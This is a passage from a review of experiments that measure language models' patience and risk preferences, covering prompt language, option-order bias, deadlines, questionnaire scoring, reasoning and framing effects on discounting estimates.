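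| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Translating the prompt from English raised the price in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Cedro and colleagues also tried seven changes within English, such as naming the kind of appointment or the user's gender, but translation had by far the largest effect. The change was starkest for Llama, whose price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English variant but passed €1,000 in Chinese. A model that refuses every sum up to €1,000 for an hour in a waiting room is probably not weighing the money against the time,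 so entries above €1,000 look more like a breakdown than a very high price.

The prices do not follow future-time reference (FTR). Chen classifies Dutch and Mandarin as weak-FTR languages, so on his hypothesis an assistant should set a lower price for a wait in those languages than in English or French. All six models set higher prices in Dutch than in English, and four set higher prices in Dutch than in French. This is only an indirect test, because a refund for an hour's inconvenience reflects the value of the user's time as well as patience.

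Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared English and Chinese prompts in choices between lotteries. GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, each played the part of 997 survey respondents from Hong Kong and 145 from Nanjing, with the respondent's age, gender, education, income and city in the prompt. From the choices the researchers estimated r in the utility function

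U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

A chooser with r = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a higher r means more aversion to risk.

| | Real respondents | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

The largest change was in GPT-4o's r for the Nanjing data. One lottery there gave an even chance of 3.85 or 0.10. With the real respondents' r, this gamble is worth as much as a certain 1.82. With GPT-4o's r, it is worth 1.51 when the prompt is in English and 0.67 when it is in Chinese. Chinese prompts moved every estimate further from the real respondents, even though most of the original data came from surveys in Chinese. The direction varied, with o1-mini becoming less averse to risk in the Hong Kong data and GPT-4o becoming more averse.

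### Skill, translation and culture

A model could answer differently in another language because it handles that language less well. Song and colleagues favour this explanation, pointing to training text that is mostly English. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) reports something similar for two open-weight models asked to predict emotional reactions in different cultures. The models did best with English prompts, and matching the prompt's language to the material's did not reliably improve results.

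Erratic answers can make a model that mostly prefers the earlier payment look more patient, because they raise its share of later choices. GPT-3.5's competence varied by language, as shown by its answers to the same-date questions, where the larger sum is always right. In Goli and Singh's regressions, differences between languages explained about 9% of the variance in those answers, against about 4% in the choices between dates. So the languages differed more in how often the model failed an easy comparison than in how often it appeared willing to wait. Malay, where GPT-3.5 chose the later payment most often, also has far less text online than Russian, where it did so least. If the languages with the most same-date errors also turned out to have the most later choices, grammar would be needed to explain little of the difference between languages.

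Guessing is a less plausible explanation for GPT-4's results, because its choices followed the interest rate and the fitted noise parameter absorbs some of the error. Guessing also would not explain why Llama and Mixtral refused every offer in Chinese, since a model that guessed would have accepted about half of them.

Translation is a separate problem because Goli and Singh had a fresh instance of GPT translate the prompts. Any mistake or odd word choice in one language therefore affected all of that language's answers. The procedure also left the choice of tense to GPT, and German and Swedish allow either a present or a future form. A phrase such as "2,000 tokens in 13 months" can even omit the verb, and the prompt then contains hardly any of the grammar being tested.

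The prompt's meaning may also have shifted in translation. The researchers translated GPT-4's written reasoning back into English and sorted it into themes with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. "Chip" is among the 20 leading words of the theme they labelled risk and uncertainty. The English prompt offers tokens, so in some languages the tokens had presumably become chips. Chips suggest a casino, and a model may well answer differently if it reads the question as one about gambling winnings.

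The same analysis led Goli and Singh to suggest that attitudes to risk might explain the future-tense gap. In strong-FTR languages, GPT-4 wrote about risk and uncertainty 21% less than average, about urgent needs 8% less, and about investment and opportunity cost 14% more. The risk figure does not fit their suggestion well. If worry about risk led to a preference for early payment, GPT-4 should have written more about risk in strong-FTR languages, where it was less patient. The investment figure fits the gap better, because someone who could invest the money has a reason to want it sooner. The gap could then come from differences in the return assumed in GPT-4's answers, without any difference in patience.

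Culture is the explanation closest to Chen's own, but it does not depend on grammar. Text in a language records how its speakers talk about saving, debt and the reliability of promises, and a model trained on that text could reflect those attitudes in its answers. Ruggeri et al. tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found that high inflation, inequality and poor financial conditions went with more extreme or inconsistent long-term choices. A prompt in the language of a country with a history of high inflation might therefore make a model less likely to choose money that arrives in three years.

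Evidence is mixed on whether prompting in a language makes models respond like people from the matching culture. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts on tasks from cross-cultural psychology. Models asked to generate a landscape included 10.7 objects on average in Chinese and 8.9 in English, in line with research on East Asian perception. Effects in the text-based tasks were inconsistent, and in one task the prompt language did not produce the expected style of thinking. In the survey across 74 countries, local language and location together did not bring the models close to national averages. Cedro and colleagues doubted that their models inferred a cost of living from the language, because prices often rose in languages not associated with a higher cost of living. In the risk experiment, the prompt named the respondent's city in both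 languages, but GPT-4o's answers for Nanjing still changed greatly, so guesses about where the respondent lives cannot be the only cause there.

Grammar can still affect how a model processes a statement. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) found that a model reading Chinese was too inclined to treat the first phrase of a sentence as the cause, and it made errors when the order was reversed. In English it handled both orders. But this result concerns word order and causal reasoning, and no comparable evidence links the future tense to a model's discount rate.

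### Varying the tense within one language

An experiment within a single language would rule out most of these alternative explanations. Chen, He and Riyanto ran one in Mandarin with human participants and found no support for the hypothesis. The same test is easy to run on a model. In German, one version of the later option would read "Sie bekommen in 13 Monaten 2.000 Tokens" and the other "Sie werden in 13 Monaten 2.000 Tokens bekommen". Both are correct German for "you will get 2,000 tokens in 13 months". The culture, the translation and the model's command of German are the same in each.

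The comparison needs a baseline, since almost any edit can change a model's answer. Cedro and colleagues found a case where a single extra space changed Gemini's answer from acceptance to refusal, even at a temperature of zero. A third version of the prompt could provide the baseline by replacing "bekommen" with "erhalten", another ordinary verb for receiving, and keeping the present tense. The results would show an effect of tense only if changing the tense shifted the choices more than changing the verb did, across many differently worded questions.

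Sample size would be no obstacle. Detecting a gap of 2.8 points around an average of 22%, with the conventional 80% probability, takes about 3,500 answers per version, or 56 for each of the 63 combinations of delay and interest. Those answers should be spread over many wordings, because answers to a single sentence are weak evidence about German in general. The amounts should also vary, because a tense effect found at 1,000 tokens might disappear at 10. In *More at Stake* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in five languages, and how much they reacted to multiplying all the payoffs by a constant depended strongly on the language of the prompt.

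The prompt should also rule out inflation and non-payment. In half the questions, the sooner payment should be today, so that the two options differ in tense. Questions that offer both payments on the same date would show whether the model can compare the amounts. The analysis should estimate δ and μ separately for each version. If the model reasons before it chooses, the experimenter also has to fix the language of the reasoning. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* that English replies were 37% shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian than when it was in English. Shorter reasoning could lead to different choices.

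A second experiment could separate the effects of language and culture by varying the prompt language and the assigned nationality independently. The model would answer in English as an American and as a German, and then in German as each. This design assumes that assigning a nationality and changing the language affect answers differently. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of interpersonal advice in 12 languages, gives some support for that assumption. The effects of its prompting methods varied substantially from model to model, so a result from one model might not hold for others.

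If an experiment within German found no effect, Chen could still reply, as he could to the human experiments, that changing a few verbs does not change a lifelong habit. With models, researchers can change the habit itself. They could train two small models on the same German text, with the future forms rewritten as present ones in one copy, and then ask both models the same questions about money.

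## Question format, option order and reasoning before the answer

A model's apparent patience can change with the form of the question, even when the words stay almost the same. The order of the options matters, as does whether the model picks an option or divides a budget, and whether it writes out reasons before it answers.

### Position bias

A model that always picks the first option, whatever the amounts and dates, would look extremely impatient if the researcher always listed the sooner payment first. If the later payment always came first, the same model would seem not to discount at all.

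Most models have a weaker lean than this, which combines with whatever trade-off they make. Adding a position term, b, to the random-choice model gives

ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = v + b, when the later option comes first

ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = v − b, when the later option comes second

where v depends on the amounts, the delay, δ and μ, and a positive b is a lean towards the first option. Suppose the choice is between 1,000 tokens today and a larger sum in a year, with δ = 100% and μ = 0.25. Without position bias, the model would be indifferent when the later payment was 2,000 tokens. Now let the lean be as strong as the effect of doubling the later payment. With the later option first, the model is indifferent at 1,000 tokens, and a researcher who used only that order would estimate a discount rate of 0%. With the sooner option first, the model is indifferent at 4,000 tokens, and the estimate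 would be 300%.

Shuffling the options keeps position bias from shifting the estimated indifference point, but it makes the model's choices look noisier than they are. At 2,000 tokens, the model takes the later payment 94% of the time in one order and 6% in the other. These average to 50%, so the pooled data put the indifference point in the right place. At 3,000 tokens, a model without position bias would take the later payment 84% of the time, but this model's average is only 61%. A researcher who fits the pooled answers without the position-bias term b will therefore treat the bias as random error and overestimate the noise parameter μ.

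The fix is also less complete when most offers are unattractive. In Goli and Singh's experiment, GPT-4 chose the later payment in 16% of its direct answers. A model would produce the same share if it picked by position on 32% of the questions and took the earlier payment on the rest. The only evidence that position was not the whole cause is that GPT-4's choices changed with the interest rate.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report results for each option order separately. In their investment test, a model chooses between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. The table shows how often five models chose the ten-year option when the prompt gave no deadline.

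| Model | Ten-year option first | Ten-year option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 100% | 92% | 96% |

Claude Haiku's 62% comes mostly from picking the second option, not from a mild preference for waiting. It picked whichever option came second in 77% of the pairs, and chose the ten-year investment in both orders in the other 23%. Claude Sonnet's average of 55% also comes mostly from picking the second option, rather than from near-indifference. Earlier GPT models tended to favour the first option, so researchers can't correct for position with a fixed adjustment and have to measure it for each model.

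An option's position matters most when the model has no strong preference between the options. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The gap between the logits for "A" and "B", divided by the temperature, is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B. If swapping the options shifts this gap by 1 toward the less likely answer, that answer becomes the more likely one if the gap was 0.5, but not if it was 5. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examined the effect of position in twelve models choosing between investments with different returns and risks. With open-weight models, they could read the logit gap directly instead of estimating it from repeated choices. They found that moving an option could change the value a model attached to it, while the model's ranking of the options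 stayed relatively stable.

Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity criterion requires a model to give the same alternative the same value under either label. A researcher can apply this to time preferences by offering the same payment, such as $100 in a month, as both A and B. Since the payments are identical, any regular preference for A must come from its label or position. Listing B before A would then separate the two effects.

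Answer formats without letters or numbers can also bias the results. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' version of the Kirby questionnaire, the model answered "now" or "later". It may be more likely to produce one of these words than the other, regardless of the payments. Shuffling the options cannot correct this bias because "later" always refers to the delayed reward.

### Choices with a deadline

Questions about patience usually have no right answer, so it is hard to tell an unusual preference from a failure to understand the question. Adding a deadline can create a right answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 960 versions of the investment question, covering ten time horizons, three reward sizes and eight framings. If the prompt sets a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a model that chooses the larger sum has made a mistake.

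Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, made this mistake about half the time. Qwen3-4B, a related model that can run with or without reasoning, made it more often when it answered directly.

| Deadline | Instruct-2507: chose ten-year option | Instruct-2507: same answer in both orders | Qwen3-4B: chose ten-year option | Qwen3-4B: same answer in both orders |
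|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 6% | 55% | 23% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% | 82% | 65% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% | 92% | 83% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a two-year deadline, Instruct-2507 changed its answer in every pair when the order of the options changed, although its pooled figures look like uncertainty. It mostly took the first option. The size of the reward and the labels made almost no difference, while the framing had a moderate effect. Qwen3-4B scored worse, giving the right answer only 24% of the time across the three deadlines. With a five-year deadline, its answers were fairly stable, but it consistently chose money that would arrive five years too late.

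Several frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, gave the right answer 95–100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reasoned about the deadline. The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year option at horizons under ten years and chose it about 99% of the time at ten, so a simple cutoff would explain their answers. They also note that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to option order at 20 and 50 years.

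This evidence for a cutoff is weak, because a model that correctly checked which payment arrived in time would also switch at exactly ten years. At 20 and 50 years both payments arrive in time, so the choice again depends on preference, and position could matter because the model has no strong preference. A deadline of seven years would separate some of the explanations. Seven years is closer to ten years than to six months, so a model that matched dates would choose the late payment, while a model that checked delivery would not. Moving the larger payment to four years and setting the deadline at five would test for a fixed cutoff at ten.

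### One questionnaire, two kinds of scoring

Judging by their Kirby questionnaire scores, the models seemed more patient than people and fairly consistent. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, and Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model each had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for the human controls. A single k fit 89% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 93% of the other models' answers, close to the 96% for the controls.

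Qwen3-4B is about five times as patient as the human controls by its questionnaire score, but somewhat less patient than they are by its median flip point, the later amount at which its answer changed. If a chooser had a single discount rate k, every flip point would imply that same k. Qwen3-4B flipped on 26 of the 27 questions, and the implied k varied widely, with a median of 0.018, a mean of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.657. Someone with a k of 0.657 would demand about 5.6 times the immediate reward to wait a week.

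The same answers can produce both results. Choosing $25 in 19 days over $14 today counts towards a low k whether the model would also have accepted a later payment of $15 or would have refused one of $24. The standard score can therefore hide large differences between questions, especially in the short-delay questions, where the offers are generous enough for a model with a fairly high k to accept.

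Qwen3-8B had a flip point on only 8 of the 27 questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues take a missing flip point as a sign of extreme present bias, because the model still rejects a later reward 20 times as large. But Qwen3-8B's k of 0.0016 implies that it chose the original later reward on about two-thirds of the questions, so at least some of the 19 missing flip points must be on those questions. There, the model either chose the later reward even when it was only slightly larger than the immediate one, or chose a modest later reward and then rejected a much larger one. Neither pattern is ordinary present bias, so the 19 missing flip points should not count as 19 cases of impatience.

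### Reasoning before the answer

When a model writes its reasons first, its final answer depends partly on them. Reasoning more than doubled the share of later choices in GPT-4 but had the opposite effect in Qwen3-4B. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason for up to 200 tokens, the number of questions with a flip point, an amount at which the model switched its choice, fell from 26 to 10. On most of the others, it took the immediate money whatever amount they offered.

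One question was a choice between $31 today and a larger sum in seven days. Qwen3-4B chose the $31 over $85, and its reasoning cited liquidity, inflation and missed opportunities. It also chose the $31 over $620, on the grounds that immediate access to the money was useful. Inflation and access to cash can be sensible reasons to prefer early payment, but they can't justify refusing 20 times as much money a week later. The reasoning repeated stock phrases from personal finance without comparing the amounts.

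Reasoning had a less clear effect on Qwen3-8B. The number of flip points rose from 8 to 12, while the median k among them fell from 0.057 to 0.046 and the mean stayed at about 0.085. The two medians cover different sets of questions, so the drop is weak evidence of greater patience. In one striking case, the model chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions after reasoning, but the prompt described a person in treatment for heroin use, and that description may explain the result better than reasoning in general.

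The written reasons also don't always match the choice. In one run with the same persona, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later".

Training a model to reason may have a different effect from asking a small model for a few sentences of reasoning. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles. The order of the options hardly changed the answers of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it strongly affected those of conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking for an explanation shifted the choices of both groups, but the conversational models' choices shifted more. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference between the two groups.

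A model can calculate the expected payoff of a gamble with stated probabilities, but it can calculate the better choice between $20 today and $30 next week only if the prompt supplies an interest rate, as some test questions in *EconEvals* (2025) do. Reasoning models could therefore be steadier on gambles without having a stable time preference. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the prompt told models to weigh the payoff of waiting against the delay, and every pair appeared twice in randomized order. Several thinking models still showed no orderly trade-off, and the thinking version of Olmo3-7B often responded more weakly or less regularly than the Llama models.

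The position of the explanation matters too. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked models to give an answer and then a reason. The reason came after the answer, so it could not affect it. These results should be grouped with direct answers, although the instruction to explain could still have influenced the choice.

### Dividing a budget

Asking a model to divide money between two dates gives more information than asking it to choose between two options. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Yiting Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this method with GPT-3.5. The model had 100 points to divide between a reward today and a reward in one month, at exchange rates that changed over 25 rounds. The researchers repeated the 25 rounds 100 times and gave the same kinds of task to 347 people in the United States.

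They tested whether the choices could all come from maximizing a single utility function. Suppose someone chooses bundle X when Y would have cost less, and later chooses Y when X would have cost less. No stable ranking can explain both choices. The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such conflicts are. It equals 1 if there are none. A score of 0.9 means the conflicts disappear only if the test treats each budget as 10% smaller.

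GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 on the time task, compared with 0.985 for people. Chen and colleagues then changed the wording of the exchange rates from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". The available choices stayed the same, because if one point buys two units, half a point buys one. In another version, the model picked from 11 ready-made divisions of the budget.

| Format of the time task | Consistency index | Runs below 0.9 | Correlation between relative price and relative quantity |
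|---|---|---|---|
| Units per point | 0.997 | not reported | −0.966 |
| Points per unit | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 |
| 11 options | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |

The correlation should be strongly negative, because a chooser normally takes less of a reward when its price rises. Restating the price nearly eliminated this response. People also became less consistent in both new formats, but less so than GPT-3.5 did. Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences from the new formats because the index had fallen so far.

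GPT-3.5 may have fallen back on common patterns in text. With the unfamiliar price format, it tended to divide the points equally, and with the 11 options, it tended to pick the first or last. When the options are listed in order along a budget line, the first puts everything on one date and the last puts everything on the other. A tendency to pick the first or last option then looks like an extreme time preference, and researchers can only tell the two apart by shuffling the options.

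In the original format, the fitted utility function put a weight of 0.504 on today's reward and 0.496 on the reward a month later. The weights for people were 0.513 and 0.487. Compounding the ratio of the weights over twelve months gives annual discount rates of

(0.504/0.496)¹² − 1 ≈ 21% for GPT-3.5

(0.513/0.487)¹² − 1 ≈ 87% for people

A later summary by Chen and Liu (2025) in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* describes the model as more patient than people. The other tasks in the experiment give a reason to doubt this. GPT-3.5's weight was also close to one half for its own payment against another person's (0.512) and for meat against tomatoes (0.501), while people's weights ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. The parameter describing how readily GPT-3.5 shifted spending towards the cheaper item was nearly the same in every task, between 0.47 and 0.52. GPT-3.5 may have been applying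 one rule for dividing points, largely regardless of what they bought. Such a rule would be highly consistent and treat today and next month almost equally without being a preference about time.

Other tests of GPT-3.5 from the same period support this doubt. When Goli and Singh asked it to choose between two dated payments, the size of the later payment barely affected its choice. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, it sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum later. The near-perfect consistency score depended on a format that did not require the model to choose between dates.

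### Models beside human benchmarks

Ross and colleagues asked nine models to choose between $1,000 after a delay of 1 month to 50 years and an amount between $0 and $1,000 now. They asked each of 217 versions of the question 100 times. For each delay, they looked for the immediate amount at which the model chose each option half the time. They then fitted a hyperbolic curve to these amounts.

Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed a competence test, which required a model to prefer some money to none and never to value a payment more when the delay was longer. All three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study by Rachlin and colleagues. A hyperbolic discount curve fit GPT-4's answers almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) but Gemini's poorly (R² = 0.57), so a single discount rate (k) summarizes Gemini's answers less well.

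Rios-Sialer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about how models compare with people. The table converts the published estimates from both sides into annual rates. For a hyperbolic k, the one-year rate is 365 × k. Ross and colleagues present their k values only in a graph, so their row gives only the direction of the difference.

| Chooser | Task | Published estimate | Annual rate | Value now of $100 in a year | Source |
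|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 | Investment, no deadline | Usually took 5 times the money for 9.5 years' wait | Below 18.5% | Over $84 | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Dividing points | Weight on today 0.504 | 21% | $83 | Chen and colleagues |
| Danish adults | Choices between payments | δ = 0.25–0.28 | 25–28% | $78–80 | Cited by Goli and Singh |
| Qwen3-8B, a Claude and a Gemini model | Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | 58% | $63 | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
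| US adults | Dividing points | Weight on today 0.513 | 87% | $54 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | 91% | $52 | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
| GPT-4, reasoned | Token choices | δ = 1.206–1.470 | 121–147% | $40–45 | Goli and Singh |
| GPT-4, direct | Token choices | δ = 1.715–2.210 | 172–221% | $31–37 | Goli and Singh |
| Kirby's human controls | Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.013 | 475% | $17 | Cited by Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
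| Qwen3-4B | Flip points, median | k = 0.018 | 657% | $13 | Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | $1,000 later or less now | k plotted | Above Rachlin's human benchmark | Below the same benchmark | Ross and colleagues |

GPT-4's direct answers imply a discount rate of roughly 200% a year. That is about seven or eight times the Danish rate, so Goli and Singh call the model impatient. But it is less than half the rate implied by Kirby's controls, so GPT-4 is patient by that standard. The Claude and Gemini results on the Kirby questionnaire are ambiguous in the same way. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe these models as far more patient than people, yet the models' rate of 58% is about twice that of the Danish respondents.

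Human benchmarks vary even among people without a diagnosed addiction who answer similar questions. *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* reports a mean k of 0.045 for its healthy controls, equivalent to about 1,640% over a year. The individual rates in this study were strongly skewed, so a few very impatient people may have raised the mean considerably. Still, a researcher could cite published human benchmarks from 25% to over 1,600%.

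Much of this range probably comes from differences in the length of the delays, since hyperbolic discounting implies higher annual rates over shorter delays. The delays in the Danish studies are closer to those used with GPT-4, and GPT-4's rate was well above the Danish rates even when the rewards were in US dollars.

Delay does not explain all the differences within one model. The table lists three rates for Qwen3-4B: below 18.5%, 91% and 657%. Under the hyperbolic formula, the model would need about $139,000 in ten years to give up $20,000 in six months if k is 0.0025, as in the questionnaire, and about $311,000 if k is 0.018, the median from the flip points. Yet it accepted $100,000 in ten years in 97% of the prompts without a deadline. The investment prompts also had different stakes and did not tell the model to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job, so the table cannot show which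 change made it more willing to wait.

The models also date from 2023 to 2026, and no model family was tested on every task. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 might reflect progress since GPT-4, but they might equally arise because the questions were about investing, where advice to think long term is common. Giving GPT-4's token questions to the newer models, and the investment questions to GPT-4, would separate these explanations. Comparing the models with people would require people to answer the same questions, as they did in Chen and colleagues' budget task.

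## Amounts, currencies and the wording of payoffs

Reward size may partly explain why Qwen3-4B's answers to different questions disagree. Its annual discount rate was about 91% on the Kirby questionnaire, where every reward is under $100, but below 18.5% in the investment test, where the smaller payment was $20,000. People also tend to be more patient when the sums are larger. Their patience depends on other features of the payoffs too, such as whether they receive the money or pay it.

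### Four effects in human choices

People who show the magnitude effect discount large amounts less steeply than small ones. Such a person might be indifferent between $10 now and $15 in a year, a rate of 50%, and between $1,000 now and $1,200 in a year, a rate of 20%. One explanation is that people notice the extra dollars as well as the percentage, so $200 seems worth a year's wait when $5 does not. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect* supports this explanation. The effect weakened, for both gains and losses, when the wording emphasized the relative difference between the two sums.

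A magnitude effect is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose collecting any later payment takes effort that a person values at $4, and they otherwise discount at 5% a year. They will want $14.50 in a year to give up $10 now, a return of 45%, but only $1,054 to give up $1,000, a return of 5.4%.

The sign effect is that people discount losses less steeply than gains. Someone who is indifferent between receiving $100 now and $130 in a year discounts gains at 30% a year. If they discounted losses at the same rate, a $110 bill due in a year would be equivalent to paying about $85 today, so they should prefer it to a $100 bill due now. Many people would rather pay the $100 now.

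The hidden-zero effect is a change in people's choices caused only by stating the zero payoffs in the options. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of a person who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option instead reads "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", the person prefers to wait. Gross, Magen and Dweck, in *The Hidden-Zero Effect*, found that stating the zeros made choices less impulsive. One of their two online samples made hypothetical choices, while the other knew that one choice might determine a real payment. Later work found that only the zero on the sooner option matters and that adding "£0 today" to the later option has no effect, possibly because people already notice what they give up by waiting but think less about what they give up by taking the money now.

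People discount less when the amounts are not round, which is called the decimal effect. Someone who takes $11.00 today over $15.00 in a month might wait if the amounts were $11.72 and $15.98, although the ratio is practically the same. The evidence comes from three experiments by Fassbender and colleagues, described in the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*. Of the 26 experiments in the review that changed how a question described the rewards, 25 changed how steeply people discounted.

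*Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* treats the magnitude effect as a context effect, because the amounts change, and the hidden-zero effect as a framing effect, because the decision stays the same. A model that shows a magnitude effect could therefore have a stable preference that depends on the amount, but a hidden-zero effect is harder to reconcile with a stable preference.

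### The same effects in language models

*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a preprint, tested language models for all four effects. The models showed the magnitude, sign and hidden-zero effects but not the decimal effect. They also discounted exponentially, whereas people tend to discount hyperbolically. The preprint concludes that the models were not simply repeating published findings about human decisions, because they should then also have shown the decimal effect and discounted hyperbolically.

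The missing decimal effect is weak support for this conclusion, because a model that had learned about human biases from its training text might well reproduce the magnitude and sign effects, which appear in textbooks, and miss the more obscure decimal effect. The exponential curves are better evidence, because hyperbolic discounting is among the best-known findings in the field. But exponential discounting is equally common in text about finance, where it is the standard way to calculate present values, so a model could have learned the curve from that text and the biases from text about psychology.

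Models sometimes recognize a classic experiment. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) asked six chatbots questions from a 1997 survey, and some answers named the bias being tested and cited the original study. Researchers could reduce this problem by replacing the familiar dollar choices with something like deliveries of grain to a warehouse.

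An earlier benchmark, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), included both larger amounts and losses, but its scoring hid their effects. It gave 35 models questions that Ruggeri et al. had used with people. The first series offered $500 now or a larger sum, such as $550, in twelve months. The second multiplied the amounts by ten, and the third asked whether the model would rather pay $500 now or a larger sum in a year. Four more questions tested for other anomalies, such as a change of choice when both payments were delayed by a year.

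Each of the three series contributed up to 5 points and each of the four extra questions up to 1, so the total score ran from 0 for always choosing the later option to 19 for always choosing the sooner one. A model that scored 5 on the small gains and 1 on the large ones would get the same total as a model that scored 3 on both, although the first has a strong magnitude effect and the second has none. For losses, under the scoring rule that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe, paying $500 now to avoid paying $550 later raises the impatience score, even though a steep discounter would put the payment off.

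The follow-up questions may also have added little information. In one published example, a model turns down $5,500 in a year for $5,000 now and is then offered $5,100 instead, which any consistent chooser would also refuse. Each model answered the questions once, at a temperature of zero. GPT-4's score was close to the human average, while other models ranged from very short-sighted to very far-sighted. Llama-2-70B was among the short-sighted models, but its chat version was among the far-sighted ones, so training a model for conversation may change its answers considerably.

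*CogBench* multiplied the amounts by ten, but the questions in *Sparks of Rationality* covered a narrower range, in three bands with later rewards of about $25, $55 and $85. A magnitude effect could easily be too small to notice over that range, especially in models whose choices did not respond to delay and premium in an orderly way.

### The embedding explanation

The framing preprint proposes a mechanism for these effects. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers that it learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Words that occur in similar contexts usually have similar embeddings. A common way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

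similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity between two words' lists of numbers is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, with only two numbers per word, if "future" is (0, 1), $10 is (0.9, 0.4) and $10,000 is (0.5, 0.9), the similarity to "future" is 0.41 for $10 and 0.87 for $10,000.

In real embeddings, large sums were closer than small ones to words about delay and the future. The researchers suggest that framing changes a model's choices by moving the options closer to words about the present or the future. This would explain the magnitude effect without any calculation of what the money is worth. They also suggest that human biases may partly arise in the same way.

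The pattern has an obvious source, since people usually write about large sums in connection with mortgages, pensions and investments. But that text also contains advice to be patient with large sums. A model could learn the advice and the word associations separately, and the embeddings would then predict its choices without causing them. The explanation also leaves unclear why the association would favour the later option. If a question offers $1,000 now or $1,500 in a year, both amounts are large, so both should be close to words about the future.

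The hidden-zero effect offers a behavioural test of the embedding explanation. Adding "and $0 in 25 weeks" to the sooner option introduces words about the future, and adding "$0 today" to the later option introduces a word about the present. If closeness to such words drives the choice, the first addition should make a model more patient and the second less patient. People respond only to the first. A model that responded to both as predicted would differ from people and support the embedding explanation.

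A causal test has to change the representation of the amount while leaving the prompt unchanged. Researchers could find the direction in the model's internal state that separates words about the future from words about the present, shift the representation of $10 along it, and see whether the model chooses the later payoff more often. Shifting the representation equally far in random directions would show how much any shift of that size changes the answer. The shifted representation would also still have to encode $10, because a shift that changed it to $10,000 would only reproduce the magnitude effect. *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Leng and Nguyen) used a similar intervention along an internal axis for risk, which changed the models' choices.

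### Exponential or hyperbolic curves

The preprint's exponential curves conflict with results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and used it to find the multiple at which the model was indifferent. The reciprocal of that multiple is the discount factor for that delay.

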